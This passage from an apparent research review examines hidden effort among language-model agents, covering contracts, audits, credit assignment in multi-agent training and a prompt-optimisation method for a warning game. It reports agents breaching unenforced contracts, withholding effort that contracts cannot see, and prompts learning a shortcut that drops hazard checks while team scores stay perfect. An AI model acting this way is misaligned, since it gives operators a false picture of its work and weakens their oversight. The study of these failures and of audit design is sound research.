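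The payment depends on somebody knowing who defected, and repetition and reputation depend on a record of actions. An agent that can hide its effort therefore escapes all three, just as it escapes sanctions in a public goods game. Mediation is a partial exception because the mediator acts for the players and doesn't need to observe them, but the mediator has to be able to do the work. It could decide that the test-writing agent will open the database plan, but to ensure that the plan is read carefully, it would have to read the plan itself.

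### Contracts that nobody enforces

Malenfant describes *The AI agent's dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025), an experiment in which models acting as principals choose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and models acting as agents choose how much costly effort to supply. In experiments with people, an incentive contract typically sets a required effort and a fine for falling short. Under a trust contract, the principal pays a fixed wage in advance and relies on the agent's goodwill. Under a bonus contract, the principal promises a voluntary payment afterwards. Only the incentive contract requires evidence of effort strong enough to justify a fine. A bonus contract can work when the principal sees the effort but could not prove it to anyone else, provided the agent believes the principal will pay.

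*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models keep agreements that nobody enforces. Pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract and carried it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoilage and delivery losses. The supplier has private information about these risks, so a customer who receives too little cannot always tell bad luck from a broken promise. Agents facing a cooperative partner broke the contract in 16 to 90% of episodes, depending on the setting, and they still broke contracts that were made easier to satisfy.

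Telling the agents not to break the contract, or describing institutional incentives to keep it, reduced breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents earned significantly less. The agents also wrote poor contracts when the environment was uncertain. In one such environment, only 3 of 9 model pairings agreed on a contract that benefited both sides. Agents rarely wrote clauses for things going wrong unless the prompt asked them to.

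An offer of pay may also have no effect on a model. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks that experimental economists use to measure human effort, such as solving many small problems for money. Varying the amount of money offered in the prompt didn't change their performance. A model that already does as well as it can can't improve in response to higher pay, so the result doesn't show that payoffs never matter. The sharing bonus did raise o3's output, in a game whose prompt made revenue the goal. A payment, like a cost, probably matters only to an agent whose instructions or training lead it to take payment into account.

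### Paying for a noisy result

A principal who can't observe an agent's effort can instead pay for a result that effort makes more likely. Hidden effort is a problem whenever a customer buys generated text, because the provider can charge for a strong model, run a cheap one, and blame any poor text on the randomness of language models.

Suppose the strong model costs 5 cents per text and the cheap one 1 cent. The customer has a quality test that the strong model's texts pass 90% of the time and the cheap model's 50%. If the customer pays a bonus of b cents for each pass, the provider earns an average of 0.9b − 5 cents per text with the strong model and 0.5b − 1 with the cheap one. The strong model is at least as profitable only if 0.4b is at least 4, so the bonus must be at least 10 cents. The customer then pays an average of at least 9 cents per text for work that costs 5.

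A better test lowers the price of honest work. If the cheap model passed only 10% of the time, a 5-cent bonus and a fixed fee of half a cent would be enough, and the customer would pay on average 5 cents, the cost of producing the text. Pooling results has a similar effect. If the provider must use one model for ten texts and earns a bonus only when at least eight pass, it earns the bonus 93% of the time with the strong model and 5% with the cheap one. Designing such a contract is therefore much like designing a statistical test, because both depend on how often each kind of provider passes.

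*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) extends the problem to an agent that secretly chooses both a model and how hard to run it, for example its token budget. Quality rises with effort but levels off. The principal pays the agent a fixed share of the value produced, and the agent switches to another model when that share passes a threshold. Suppose a cheap model produces 6 points of value at a cost of 1, and a strong one produces 10 points at a cost of 4. The agent switches to the strong model only when its share reaches three quarters, which leaves the principal 2.5 points. The principal could keep 5 points by paying a sixth of the value for the cheap model, so it would choose that model even though the strong one creates a larger surplus.

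Sreenivas and Larson calibrated this model with publicly available language models on two sets of test questions, one in mathematics and one covering many subjects. Simple learning algorithms made the choices for both sides and converged on strategies close to the predicted ones. The result supports the theory of the contract but does not show that a language model would respond to it the same way.

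Pay for results works badly when the work prevents rare accidents. Suppose one database plan in 20 contains a destructive step, and reading the plan costs the agent 3 points. Reading raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, so if the agent has no other stake, a bonus for each success must be at least 60 points to make reading worthwhile. That is far more than the 10 points the check saves the team on average. A fine of 60 points after each disaster would cost the operator nothing when the agent works properly, but the agent must have 60 points to lose.

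### How often an audit must happen

An audit avoids waiting for an accident by inspecting the effort itself on some occasions. Let c be what the agent saves by shirking, p the chance of an inspection and F the penalty for being caught. An agent that shirks saves c for certain and expects to lose pF, so it gains nothing by shirking if

pF ≥ c.

If reading the plan costs 3 points and skipping it carries a penalty of 15, inspecting one plan in five is enough to remove the gain from skipping. The 60% threshold in Nalbantian and Schotter's inspection experiment is also the ratio of effort cost to penalty, because full effort cost the students 56.25 points and a failed inspection cost them 93.75.

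Inspectors make mistakes. If an inspection catches a shirking agent with probability d and wrongly accuses a careful one with probability f, the condition becomes p(d − f)F ≥ c. With d at 70% and f at 20%, the operator in the example would have to inspect two plans in five. If d and f were equal, inspections would give no incentive to work, however large the penalty.

Larger penalties can deter withheld effort with fewer inspections, but an agent can lose only what it has at stake, and a false accusation does more harm as the penalty grows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that monitoring relies on the assumptions that the supervisor can easily verify intermediate work and that the agents below it have no reason to distort what they reveal. Planting known faults in some plans would make it easier to check whether an agent had read them carefully,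 as long as the agent cannot tell a planted fault from a real one.

No published experiment appears to have tested the audit condition on language-model agents by varying both the chance of inspection and the penalty. The nearest evidence is the institutional incentives in the catering contract, but these were presented as text in a prompt and did not include a range of audit rates.

With one change, Malenfant's experiment with the scripted partner could serve as the test. If an agent that chose the local action risked a fine F with probability p, the boundary, or the private share needed for a query, would move from 0.35 + k to 0.35 + k − pF, where k is the query cost. At a query cost of 0.10, a one-in-five chance of losing 0.50 points should lower the boundary from 0.45 to 0.35. Sol and Nemotron followed the original boundary closely, but all their payoffs were certain, and they might be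 less exact when they have to weigh a probability. The audit would not improve the behavior of an agent like Fable, which helped almost regardless of its share.

### Contracts that see the action but not the effort

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what contracts achieve when effort is hidden. It starts from prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts set in stories about AI risks, such as two companies deciding whether to enforce safeguards against fraud. Each player chose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to put in high or low effort. A contract could depend on the first choice but not the second.

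Before playing, the two agents could negotiate for up to five turns. In one condition, nobody enforced their agreement. In another, a separate model translated it into a program that could fine a player, move points between the players or change a player's action. The program could replace "defect" with "cooperate", but it did not change the player's chosen effort level.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 18 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 30 and its partner gets 0. Once the contract has forced both players to cooperate, their only remaining choice is effort, and a fixed rule determines each player's payoff as follows:

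| Own effort | Partner makes high effort | Partner makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 13 |
| Low | 18 | 12 |

If both players work hard, they earn 32 together, the highest possible total. A player can gain 2 by working less, but its partner then loses 3. The contract cannot prevent this because it treats both effort levels alike.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing against a copy of itself. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the total payoff, and gave a third set neither instruction. Each model played 30 scenarios five times in every condition. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in the best possible outcome, averaged over the five models.

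| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

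With enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated in 82% of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and 98% in the stag hunt, but reached the best outcome in only about 40% and 32% of games. Huang and colleagues report gaps of 60 and 68 points between selfish and prosocial agents. (The averages in the table give 61 and 66 when both groups have enforced contracts.) In the versions without an effort choice, the gap was only 16 points in each game and could have been due to chance. This comparison is good evidence that selfish agents respond to enforced contracts by replacing open defection with low effort, which the contracts cannot prevent.

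The size of the gap depends partly on the measure, which counts a game as a failure unless both players cooperate with high effort. In the example above, a game in which one player slackens has a total of 31 but scores the same as mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as many points as prosocial agents without a contract. In the stag hunt, they earned 87% as many.

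The published payoffs also mean that a contract could be more effective than those figures suggest. A player whose partner slacks off earns 13 with high effort instead of 12, so in equilibrium one player works hard and the other does not. Without a contract, self-interested players defect and earn 4 each, or 8 together. A contract that forces cooperation can raise their total to 31, a gain of 23 out of a possible 24 points. The proportion is the same in every prisoner's dilemma built by this rule.

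Two copies of one model will find it hard to agree on which one slacks off, especially since the negotiation rules forbid them to mention effort. If each player chose at random, with odds that left the other indifferent between working hard and slacking off, both would work hard in only one game in nine. The selfish agents did better than that on average, but results varied widely by model. Under enforced contracts, GPT-4o reached the best outcome in 0.7% of prisoner's dilemmas and Gemma in 60.7%.

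### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that contracts alone are not enough. They represent what a contract can express as a division of all possible situations into groups, with one rule for each group. If the best action differs between situations in the same group, no single rule can fit them all.

The theorem applies under a condition called strict incontractibility. Whichever available contract self-interested agents use, even their best equilibrium gives a lower total payoff, on average, than the best possible actions would.

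Strict incontractibility means that under any contract, there is a positive probability of a situation in which no efficient combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium in such a situation is inefficient and therefore loses some payoff. The loss in all other situations is zero or more, so the average loss must be positive. The assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. Holmstrom's theorem is more informative because it derives inefficiency from the requirement that payments add up to the output.

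The two supporting results about when the condition holds are more substantive. The first is that if defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, the contract must pay the agent the same amount either way, so the payment doesn't affect its decision and the original temptation remains. The same reasoning applies in the matrix games, where the hidden choice is low effort rather than defection. The contract adds the same amount to both of a cooperating player's possible payoffs, 16 and 18.

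The second result is that if the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the contract can impose, cooperation is not an equilibrium, even when the contract detects every defection. This is the audit condition with an inspection chance of 100%. A stronger penalty or better evidence can make the theorem's condition fail, so that the theorem no longer applies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply to contracts that can cover everything relevant, or to unlimited payments for the right outcome, but argue that such contracts are unrealistic.

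An operator therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether contracts will be good enough for a particular system. The loss it guarantees may also be tiny, because the lower bound is the smallest loss from any inefficient combination of actions, multiplied by the probability of the least likely situation.

### How much prosociality the gap requires

A prosocial agent in this model maximises its own payoff u plus a weight λ times the total payoff W:

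V = u + λW.

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish. As λ grows, its own payoff matters less beyond its contribution to the total. In the example, reducing effort gains the agent 2 points but lowers the total by 1, so the agent will keep working hard only if λ is at least 2. At λ = 2, it values a point for its partner two thirds as much as a point for itself, because its own payoff also counts toward the total. The threshold for λ is the same in all games built by the rule.

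Huang and colleagues estimated λ for each model from its play in the games with no effort choice, no contract and no instruction about whose payoff to value. Their method allows for some randomness in the models' choices. The table compares the estimates with how often pairs given no such instruction reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval | Best outcome, no contract (%) | Best outcome, enforced contract (%) |
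|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28 to 10.00 | 44.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 0.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 2.0 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, is above the threshold. Its λ is uncertain because its choices were so noisy that quite different values fit them almost equally well, and the upper end of its interval is the largest value the search allowed. GPT-5.4 Mini's estimate of zero is the smallest value the search allowed. A negative λ fit its choices better, which would mean it was willing to give up some of its own payoff to lower the total.

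From these estimates, Huang and colleagues conclude that four of the five models would not close the gap without an explicit prosocial intervention. Their results with enforced contracts contradict this. The four models with estimates near zero reached the best outcome in 80 to 96% of prisoner's dilemmas, although a selfish agent would have withheld effort, which the contract could not detect. Across all five models, the gap between prosocial pairs and pairs given neither a selfish nor a prosocial instruction was 13 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 15 in the stag hunt. These gaps are no larger than the one between selfish and prosocial agents when effort was not a factor.

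A model's λ therefore doesn't seem to be fixed across settings. Agreements apparently changed what these models tried to achieve. One published example prompt includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms", which may explain much of the effect. It would also explain why unenforced agreements worked about as well as enforced ones in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the stag hunt. Agents told to be selfish gained little from an agreement unless it was enforced.

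The stories may also have contributed, because lax safeguards against fraud sound worse than a low number in a table, and moral descriptions raised cooperation in Backmann and colleagues' games. An experimenter could separate these influences by removing the sentence about honouring commitments and retelling the same games in neutral terms.

The prosocial results show less about the models' dispositions than they seem to. These agents were given a table of payoffs and told to maximise the total, so they only had to find the largest sum. Their near-perfect scores show that the models interpreted the instruction correctly and followed it, just as the selfish agents' low scores reflect an instruction to be selfish. No condition tests a model that gives others' payoffs only moderate weight, the case for which the theory makes its most specific prediction.

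### Contracts that the agents wrote badly

Huang and colleagues also tested contracts in a repeated fishing game with visible catches. Five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish for up to 12 months. In the basic version, the remaining fish doubled each month up to the lake's limit, so the group could catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. In another version, the growth rate varied at random. The number of prosocial agents ranged from none to five.

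Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons in the basic version and had no clear effect in the other version, mainly because agents wrote limits far below what the lake could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was demonstrably inefficient.

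These contracts failed because they were poorly drafted, not because anyone's effort was hidden. Selfish agents still tried to catch too much in 28.2% of rounds under enforced contracts and 38.7% under unenforced ones.

The prosocial prompt in this game asked agents to care about the others, but it also changed their stated reward. An agent that caught 10 fish while the others caught 40 would "get 50 as reward". A purely selfish agent that believed this would act in the same way, because it would expect to receive the full benefit of the group's catch. The fishing results are therefore as much evidence about the effect of a larger private share as about the value of prosocial agents.

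### When only some agents are prosocial

An agent that works hard for the group is easy to exploit. In the example game without a contract, a prosocial agent that cooperates with high effort against a selfish defector ends up with −2 points, while the defector gets 28. Huang and colleagues warn that even one defector can cause a group's shared resource to collapse, and that it gains most when there are no other exploiters. Their proof that prosocial agents do better individually than selfish ones compares all-prosocial groups with all-selfish groups.

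A contract makes prosocial agents safer even when effort cannot be observed. If the contract forces both players to cooperate, the prosocial agent's worst result rises from −2 to 13, and the most a selfish partner can earn falls from 28 to 18. The contract limits the damage from selfish partners, while the agent's prosocial disposition supplies the effort that the contract cannot enforce.

Tewolde and colleagues object that prosocial prompts and training depend on the willingness of users and developers to adopt them. Their simulation gives this objection some support. Without any mechanism, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and it earned the least. As more successful models became more common, GPT-4o disappeared from the population. It is also the only model whose estimated λ was clearly above zero, so competition removed the disposition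 that Huang and colleagues recommend.

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code and work only with partners whose prosociality they can verify. A prosocial instruction in a system prompt would be easy to check, but it guarantees little if the same model helps in one setting and withholds effort in another, as Sol and Fable did when Malenfant changed the prompt but kept the payoffs the same. A partner would still need to audit how the agent behaves when its effort is hidden.

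## How training and prompt optimisation change the behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely when a high reward follows it. When several agents train together, the simplest method gives each of them the team's whole reward. This aligns each agent's incentive with the team's, but an agent can still learn to do little, because the reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed.

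When agents are trained on a shared team reward, the benefit of one agent's effort is harder to detect. Suppose each of n agents adds an amount to the team's reward that varies independently at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and careful work would raise one agent's average contribution by 0.1. The variance of the reward is 1 if the trainer scores that agent alone, and n if it scores the whole team. The number of episodes needed to detect the gain is proportional to this variance, so a team of ten needs about ten times as many. In any single episode, an idle agent is rewarded if its colleagues succeed, and a careful agent goes unrewarded if they fail. These errors cancel out over enough episodes, but an agent may settle into a habit long before then.

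### The lazy agent problem

Researchers met this problem before they trained teams of language models. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in small mazes on a single team reward. When one network controlled both agents, training could leave one active and the other "lazy". This happens when one agent learns something useful and the other's exploration then interferes with it. The interference lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stop exploring.

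In their example, a two-player football team is trained with the number of goals as its reward. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots turn out worse on average, and the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. That player loses the chance to improve, but this is not free-riding in the economic sense, because the player gives up nothing by shooting and avoiding it helps the team for the moment.

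An older remedy, difference rewards, gives agent i the reward Dᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ, where R is the team's reward and R₋ᵢ is what the team would have earned without that agent's action. An idle agent then earns nothing, however well the other agents do. These rewards need not add up to R, so Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule them out. Sunehag and colleagues point out that the method requires knowledge of the system's state that a trainer may not have.

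Their own method learns the contributions from experience. It estimates a value Qᵢ for each agent from what that agent has observed and done, and requires only that these values add up to the team's value:

Q ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value by its own estimate. In the two-player tasks, this worked much better than using one central controller or training each agent separately on the team reward.

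### Lazy agents in mathematical reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in ReMA, a system in which one language model acts as both a planner, which decides what to do next, and a worker, which carries out the calculations. The two roles take turns, and training gives every turn the same credit for the final answer. The worker often left its turn blank or summarised what the planner had written, until the planner was doing almost all the reasoning.

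In one study, researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the worker's fell almost to zero during training. The worker's laziness is surprising because the agents act in sequence, so an empty turn also harms the turns that follow. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%. Instructions to avoid trivial responses raised the trained pair's score to 75.6%.

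Part of the cause is that the training formula divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the dialogue. If a two-turn dialogue and a four-turn dialogue both reach the right answer, each turn counts for one half in the first and one quarter in the second. Training therefore reinforces the shorter dialogue more strongly, and early in training, dialogues with a lazy worker were shorter. Zhang and colleagues claim that the same bias favours short dialogues when both answers are wrong, but their formula implies the opposite, because a larger weight then means a larger penalty.

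Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by the number of turns. It also credits each turn for its influence on the next, averaged over similar turns in other attempts. (As printed, the influence formula subtracts in the wrong order, so it would favour turns with little influence unless a later rescaling step reverses the sign.) Finally, it lets the worker discard its earlier answers and start again, and rewards the worker if doing so makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one.

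The table gives average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| System | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two roles, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two roles, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two roles, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA training improved the average despite the lazy worker, but the pair still did worse than one trained agent. With all three changes, the pair did better. Each change seems to contribute. On a set of olympiad problems, the 7B model scored 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% with the old division restored, 45.3% without the credit for influence and 50.6% without restarts.

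The worker had no private cost or separate reward, and both roles used the same model weights. So a developer who finds an agent contributing little after joint training can't conclude that it has learned to put its own payoff first.

### Credit by removing an agent

Difference rewards are easier to compute for language models, because a trainer can run the same problem again without one agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. The Solver also answers alone, and the Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's solo score. The Thinker therefore gets no credit when the Solver would have been right anyway, and loses credit when its reasoning misleads the Solver.

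This method raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems, compared with a shared reward for the four models in the main comparison. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different training algorithm, OLMo3-7B's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The method also used more computation than the shared reward because it scores the extra answers.

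The modest gains fit the theory. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's own score leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, as long as that score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can make the learning signal less noisy, but it doesn't give the Thinker a new goal, so it won't help much if noise was not the main obstacle.

Longer chains of agents need more elaborate comparisons. *COSAC* (2026) credits each agent for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents after it, without extra reward calls. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) reruns a conversation from the point where an agent could have written something else. A trainer can restore a text conversation exactly, but resetting a physical environment is difficult or impossible.

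According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), free-riding under a shared reward remains an open problem, partly because methods that compare many combinations of agents may need too much computation for teams of 100 or more. The survey also describes teams in which the coordinating agent sends most tasks to one other agent. It is also hard to give credit for a decision not to involve an agent, because no record exists of what that agent would have done. Similarly, when no agent looks for a warning, no record exists of whether it would have found one.

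### Teaching small models to warn each other

In Malenfant's warning game, the trainer can teach every step directly. Imitation training used scripted games in which the agents queried, posted a warning and acted on it. In reinforcement learning, 85% of the reward was for choosing the scripted action and the rest was for the form of the answer. Neither method relied on a shared result, so neither faced the credit problem.

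The table shows the effect on information transfer and team success, in percent. The figures are averages over 15 settings with different query costs, team rewards and team sizes, so they differ from the two-agent results with named and anonymous notes.

| Model | Training | Information transfer | Team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Imitation | 3.7 → 68.3 | 0.9 → 64.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Imitation | 0.4 → 6.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 |
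| OLMo-7B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 11.2 → 62.0 | 1.2 → 38.8 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | Imitation | 52.7 → 46.2 | 27.3 → 35.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Imitation | 11.0 → 9.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 |

SmolLM3 learned the whole sequence, but Qwen3-0.6B learned only the first step, querying. Its query rate rose from 0.4% to 74.5%, but the facts it uncovered rarely led its partner to choose correctly. Measuring only queries would therefore overstate how helpful training made this model. OLMo-7B already queried often before training, and training fixed the later steps. The gain for OLMo3.1-32B is uncertain because its training runs varied by 17 points around their average.

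Reinforcement learning alone barely changed SmolLM3's behaviour. One likely reason is that the method learns by comparing five attempts at the same decision. SmolLM3 queried only 4.7% of the time, so about four in five groups would have contained no query to reward. The learning rate was also 200 times lower than in imitation training. When Malenfant used imitation first and reinforcement afterwards, SmolLM3 reached the same 64.7% as with imitation alone, but results varied less across its three runs.

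These results are stronger evidence about ability than about willingness. A model that copies scripted queries may query regardless of its private share, or it may have learned when querying is worthwhile. Repeating the private-share experiment with the trained models would help distinguish these possibilities.

### A shortcut that makes warnings unnecessary

Prompt optimisation searches for better instructions without changing the model's weights. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser in which a language model reads records of earlier attempts, writes reflections on them and proposes a revised prompt. Across six tasks, the optimiser outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Malenfant applied GEPA to the warning game, with each model revising its own prompts. When revising, the model saw each game's score and a record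 of play that omitted the hidden hazards. There are no results for Fable because its provider refused the revision requests, labelling them as cyber-related.

With optimised prompts, Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100.0%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the unsafe option always has the highest visible value. The rules do not mention this pattern, but an optimiser can infer it from the scores of many games. All three of Muse's optimised prompts told agents to treat the highest-valued option as unsafe and take the next one.

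This strategy earned the highest possible score. An agent that queries in a successful team earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 points. An agent that uses the shortcut gets the same two rewards, avoids the 0.10-point deduction for querying and keeps its local reward of 0.35, for a total of 1.00. The agents were not withholding needed help, since each could already predict its own hazard. An operator who looked only at team success would see perfect cooperation, even though the agents had stopped checking.

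Malenfant then kept the optimised prompts unchanged and changed how the visible values relate to the unsafe option. In the balanced version of the game, the visible values are unrelated to which option is unsafe. In the reversed version, the lowest-valued option is unsafe. The table gives team success in percent for each prompt.

| Prompt | Query rate, original | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
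| Muse, all three prompts | 0.3 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Opus, first prompt | 0.0 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Opus, second prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Opus, third prompt | 1.6 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |

Opus's average success rates of 100.0%, 41.7% and 33.3% are therefore misleading, because no Opus prompt was partly reliable. One prompt always queried and always succeeded, and the other two relied on the shortcut. The optimiser had little reason to prefer the query, because the two shortcut prompts scored 1.0 in validation and the querying prompt scored 0.55, exactly the payoffs of the two strategies.

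In the reversed game, agents given the shortcut prompts never chose an unsafe option. They failed by rejecting the best option, which was now safe, and taking the second best. An operator who counted only accidents would miss this failure.

Other models also split between querying and using the shortcut. Nemotron reached 97.9% team success, querying almost every time with one prompt and using the shortcut with two others. OLMo3.1-32B succeeded in 91.1% of games with a 98.4% query rate, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 77.1% without querying. Qwen3-4B's three prompts contained different rules. With one, success fell from 25.0% to zero when the pattern was reversed. With another, it stayed between 21.9% and 28.9% in every version of the game, and with the third it was highest in the reversed game.

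The unadapted models are an unreliable baseline for these tests. Unadapted Opus queried in 90.0% of decisions in the original game and in none in the balanced game. A difference in the starting prompts is a more likely cause than the pattern, because the 90.0% figure comes from a separate evaluation and nothing Opus reads before deciding whether to query depends on the pattern.

### How CREDIT rewards a useful query

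Malenfant designed CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) to stop the optimiser from finding this shortcut. GEPA still writes the candidate prompts, but CREDIT decides which games they face and how to score them:

1. From each visible game, CREDIT makes four versions that look identical to the agents before they query. In each version, one of each agent's two most valuable options is unsafe. No rule based only on the visible text can solve all four.
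2. For each agent and version, it plays the game with a query, and again with every valid local action in place of the query. It regenerates only the later steps that the change affects.
3. It subtracts the best score without the query from the score with it. The difference is the query's net gain, G, which includes the query cost and the forgone local reward.
4. The agent's credit is the smallest G among the four versions, or zero if that is negative. The agent earns credit only if it queried in all four.

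End-to-end scoring makes a query look worthless if the warning is garbled or the recipient ignores it. CREDIT therefore trains the steps in stages. The first stage teaches the agent to choose between querying and local work, while the program supplies a correct warning and a partner that responds to it. The second forces a query and teaches the agent to report the result accurately. The third supplies a correct warning and teaches the recipient to use it. In the last stage, the agents carry out all the steps themselves. Each stage starts from the previous stage's prompts, and the stages use at most 6,000 scoring calls in total.

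The credit rule can deny credit to a query that helps on average. Suppose both agents query and succeed, for an average score of 0.55. If one does local work instead, the average score falls to 0.20 when its uninformed partner chooses wrongly, but rises to 0.775 when the partner guesses correctly. The net gain from the query is 0.35 in the first case and −0.225 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the query gains 0.0625 on average, but it earns no credit because the smallest gain is negative.

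Any partner that consistently picks one of its two best options will be right in some of the four versions, so a query that helps such a partner earns no credit, however reliably both agents carry out their roles. For this reason, all three of Opus's final prompts had zero credit on the validation games. They still reached 0.60 on a combined score, which also includes valid output and correct use of warnings, and this was enough to end the last stage.

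The lesson that querying is worthwhile must have come from elsewhere, most likely the first stage. There, CREDIT finds the worst result of each action separately and compares them, which in the example means 0.55 with the query and 0.20 without it. Comparing averages would not have worked as well, because over the four versions a pair that never queries and always picks the highest-valued options earns 0.55 on average, the same as a pair that always queries. Identical-looking cases remove the shortcut, but querying becomes the better strategy only when actions are judged by their worst case.

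### Results for five models

Malenfant optimised three prompts per model with each method. The table gives query rates and information transfer in the original game, in percent.

| Model | Queries, GEPA | Queries, CREDIT | Transfer, GEPA | Transfer, CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 100.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 33.9 | 100.0 | 33.9 | 100.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 23.7 | 99.0 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
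| Gemma 4B | 70.8 | about 92 | 30.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 | 66.7 | 0.3 | about 50–56 |

Muse and Opus succeeded in every game with their CREDIT prompts, whichever option was unsafe. Muse's previous strategy had failed when the pattern changed. Opus gained less because it already queried in most games before any optimisation.

The smaller models still made mistakes after querying. OLMo-7B queried almost every time, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of games in the original version and 52 to 54% in the balanced and reversed versions. The 42.2% matches the rate expected if each agent independently received and used its warning 64.8% of the time. Gemma's success rate rose from 26.0% in the original version to 40.6% in the balanced version and 47.9% in the reversed one.

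Whether CREDIT improved Qwen3-4B depends on the baseline. In the main evaluation of unadapted models, Qwen3-4B queried 64.8% of the time and transferred information at a rate of 50.9%, about the same as with CREDIT. In the control runs for the changed-pattern tests, it never queried. CREDIT may only have preserved querying behaviour that GEPA's prompts removed.

CREDIT also needs a trainer who knows the hidden hazards and can replay a game with different hazards. In the database pipeline, the planted faults that help with audits could also be used for CREDIT if the operator reran the agents with and without the check. That would be expensive and cover only the kinds of fault the operator thought to plant.

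### Waste or insurance?

Agents trained with CREDIT keep querying when it no longer helps. Opus queried in every game, but the share of its queries that improved the score fell from 100% in the original version to 25% in the balanced one and 0% in the reversed one. For Muse, the shares were 40.9%, 33.3% and 7.3%. Opus's figures make sense if it picks the highest-valued option when it has no warning, because that option is always unsafe in the original game, unsafe a quarter of the time in the balanced one and never unsafe in the reversed one.

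The table shows how much this habit lowers scores under the game's payoffs. It gives the average score of three simple strategies, assuming that agents without a query always answer their local question correctly. The balanced figures use the success rates of the models that followed each strategy.

| Strategy of both agents | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always query and use the warning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
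| Never query, take the highest-valued option | 0.35 | 0.775 | 1.00 |
| Never query, take the second-highest option | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Always querying would have the lowest average score of the three strategies if the three versions were equally likely, but it has the best worst case. It therefore protects agents that don't know which version they are in. When they do know, and the highest-valued option is safe, querying has no benefit and lowers each pair's average score by 0.45 points.

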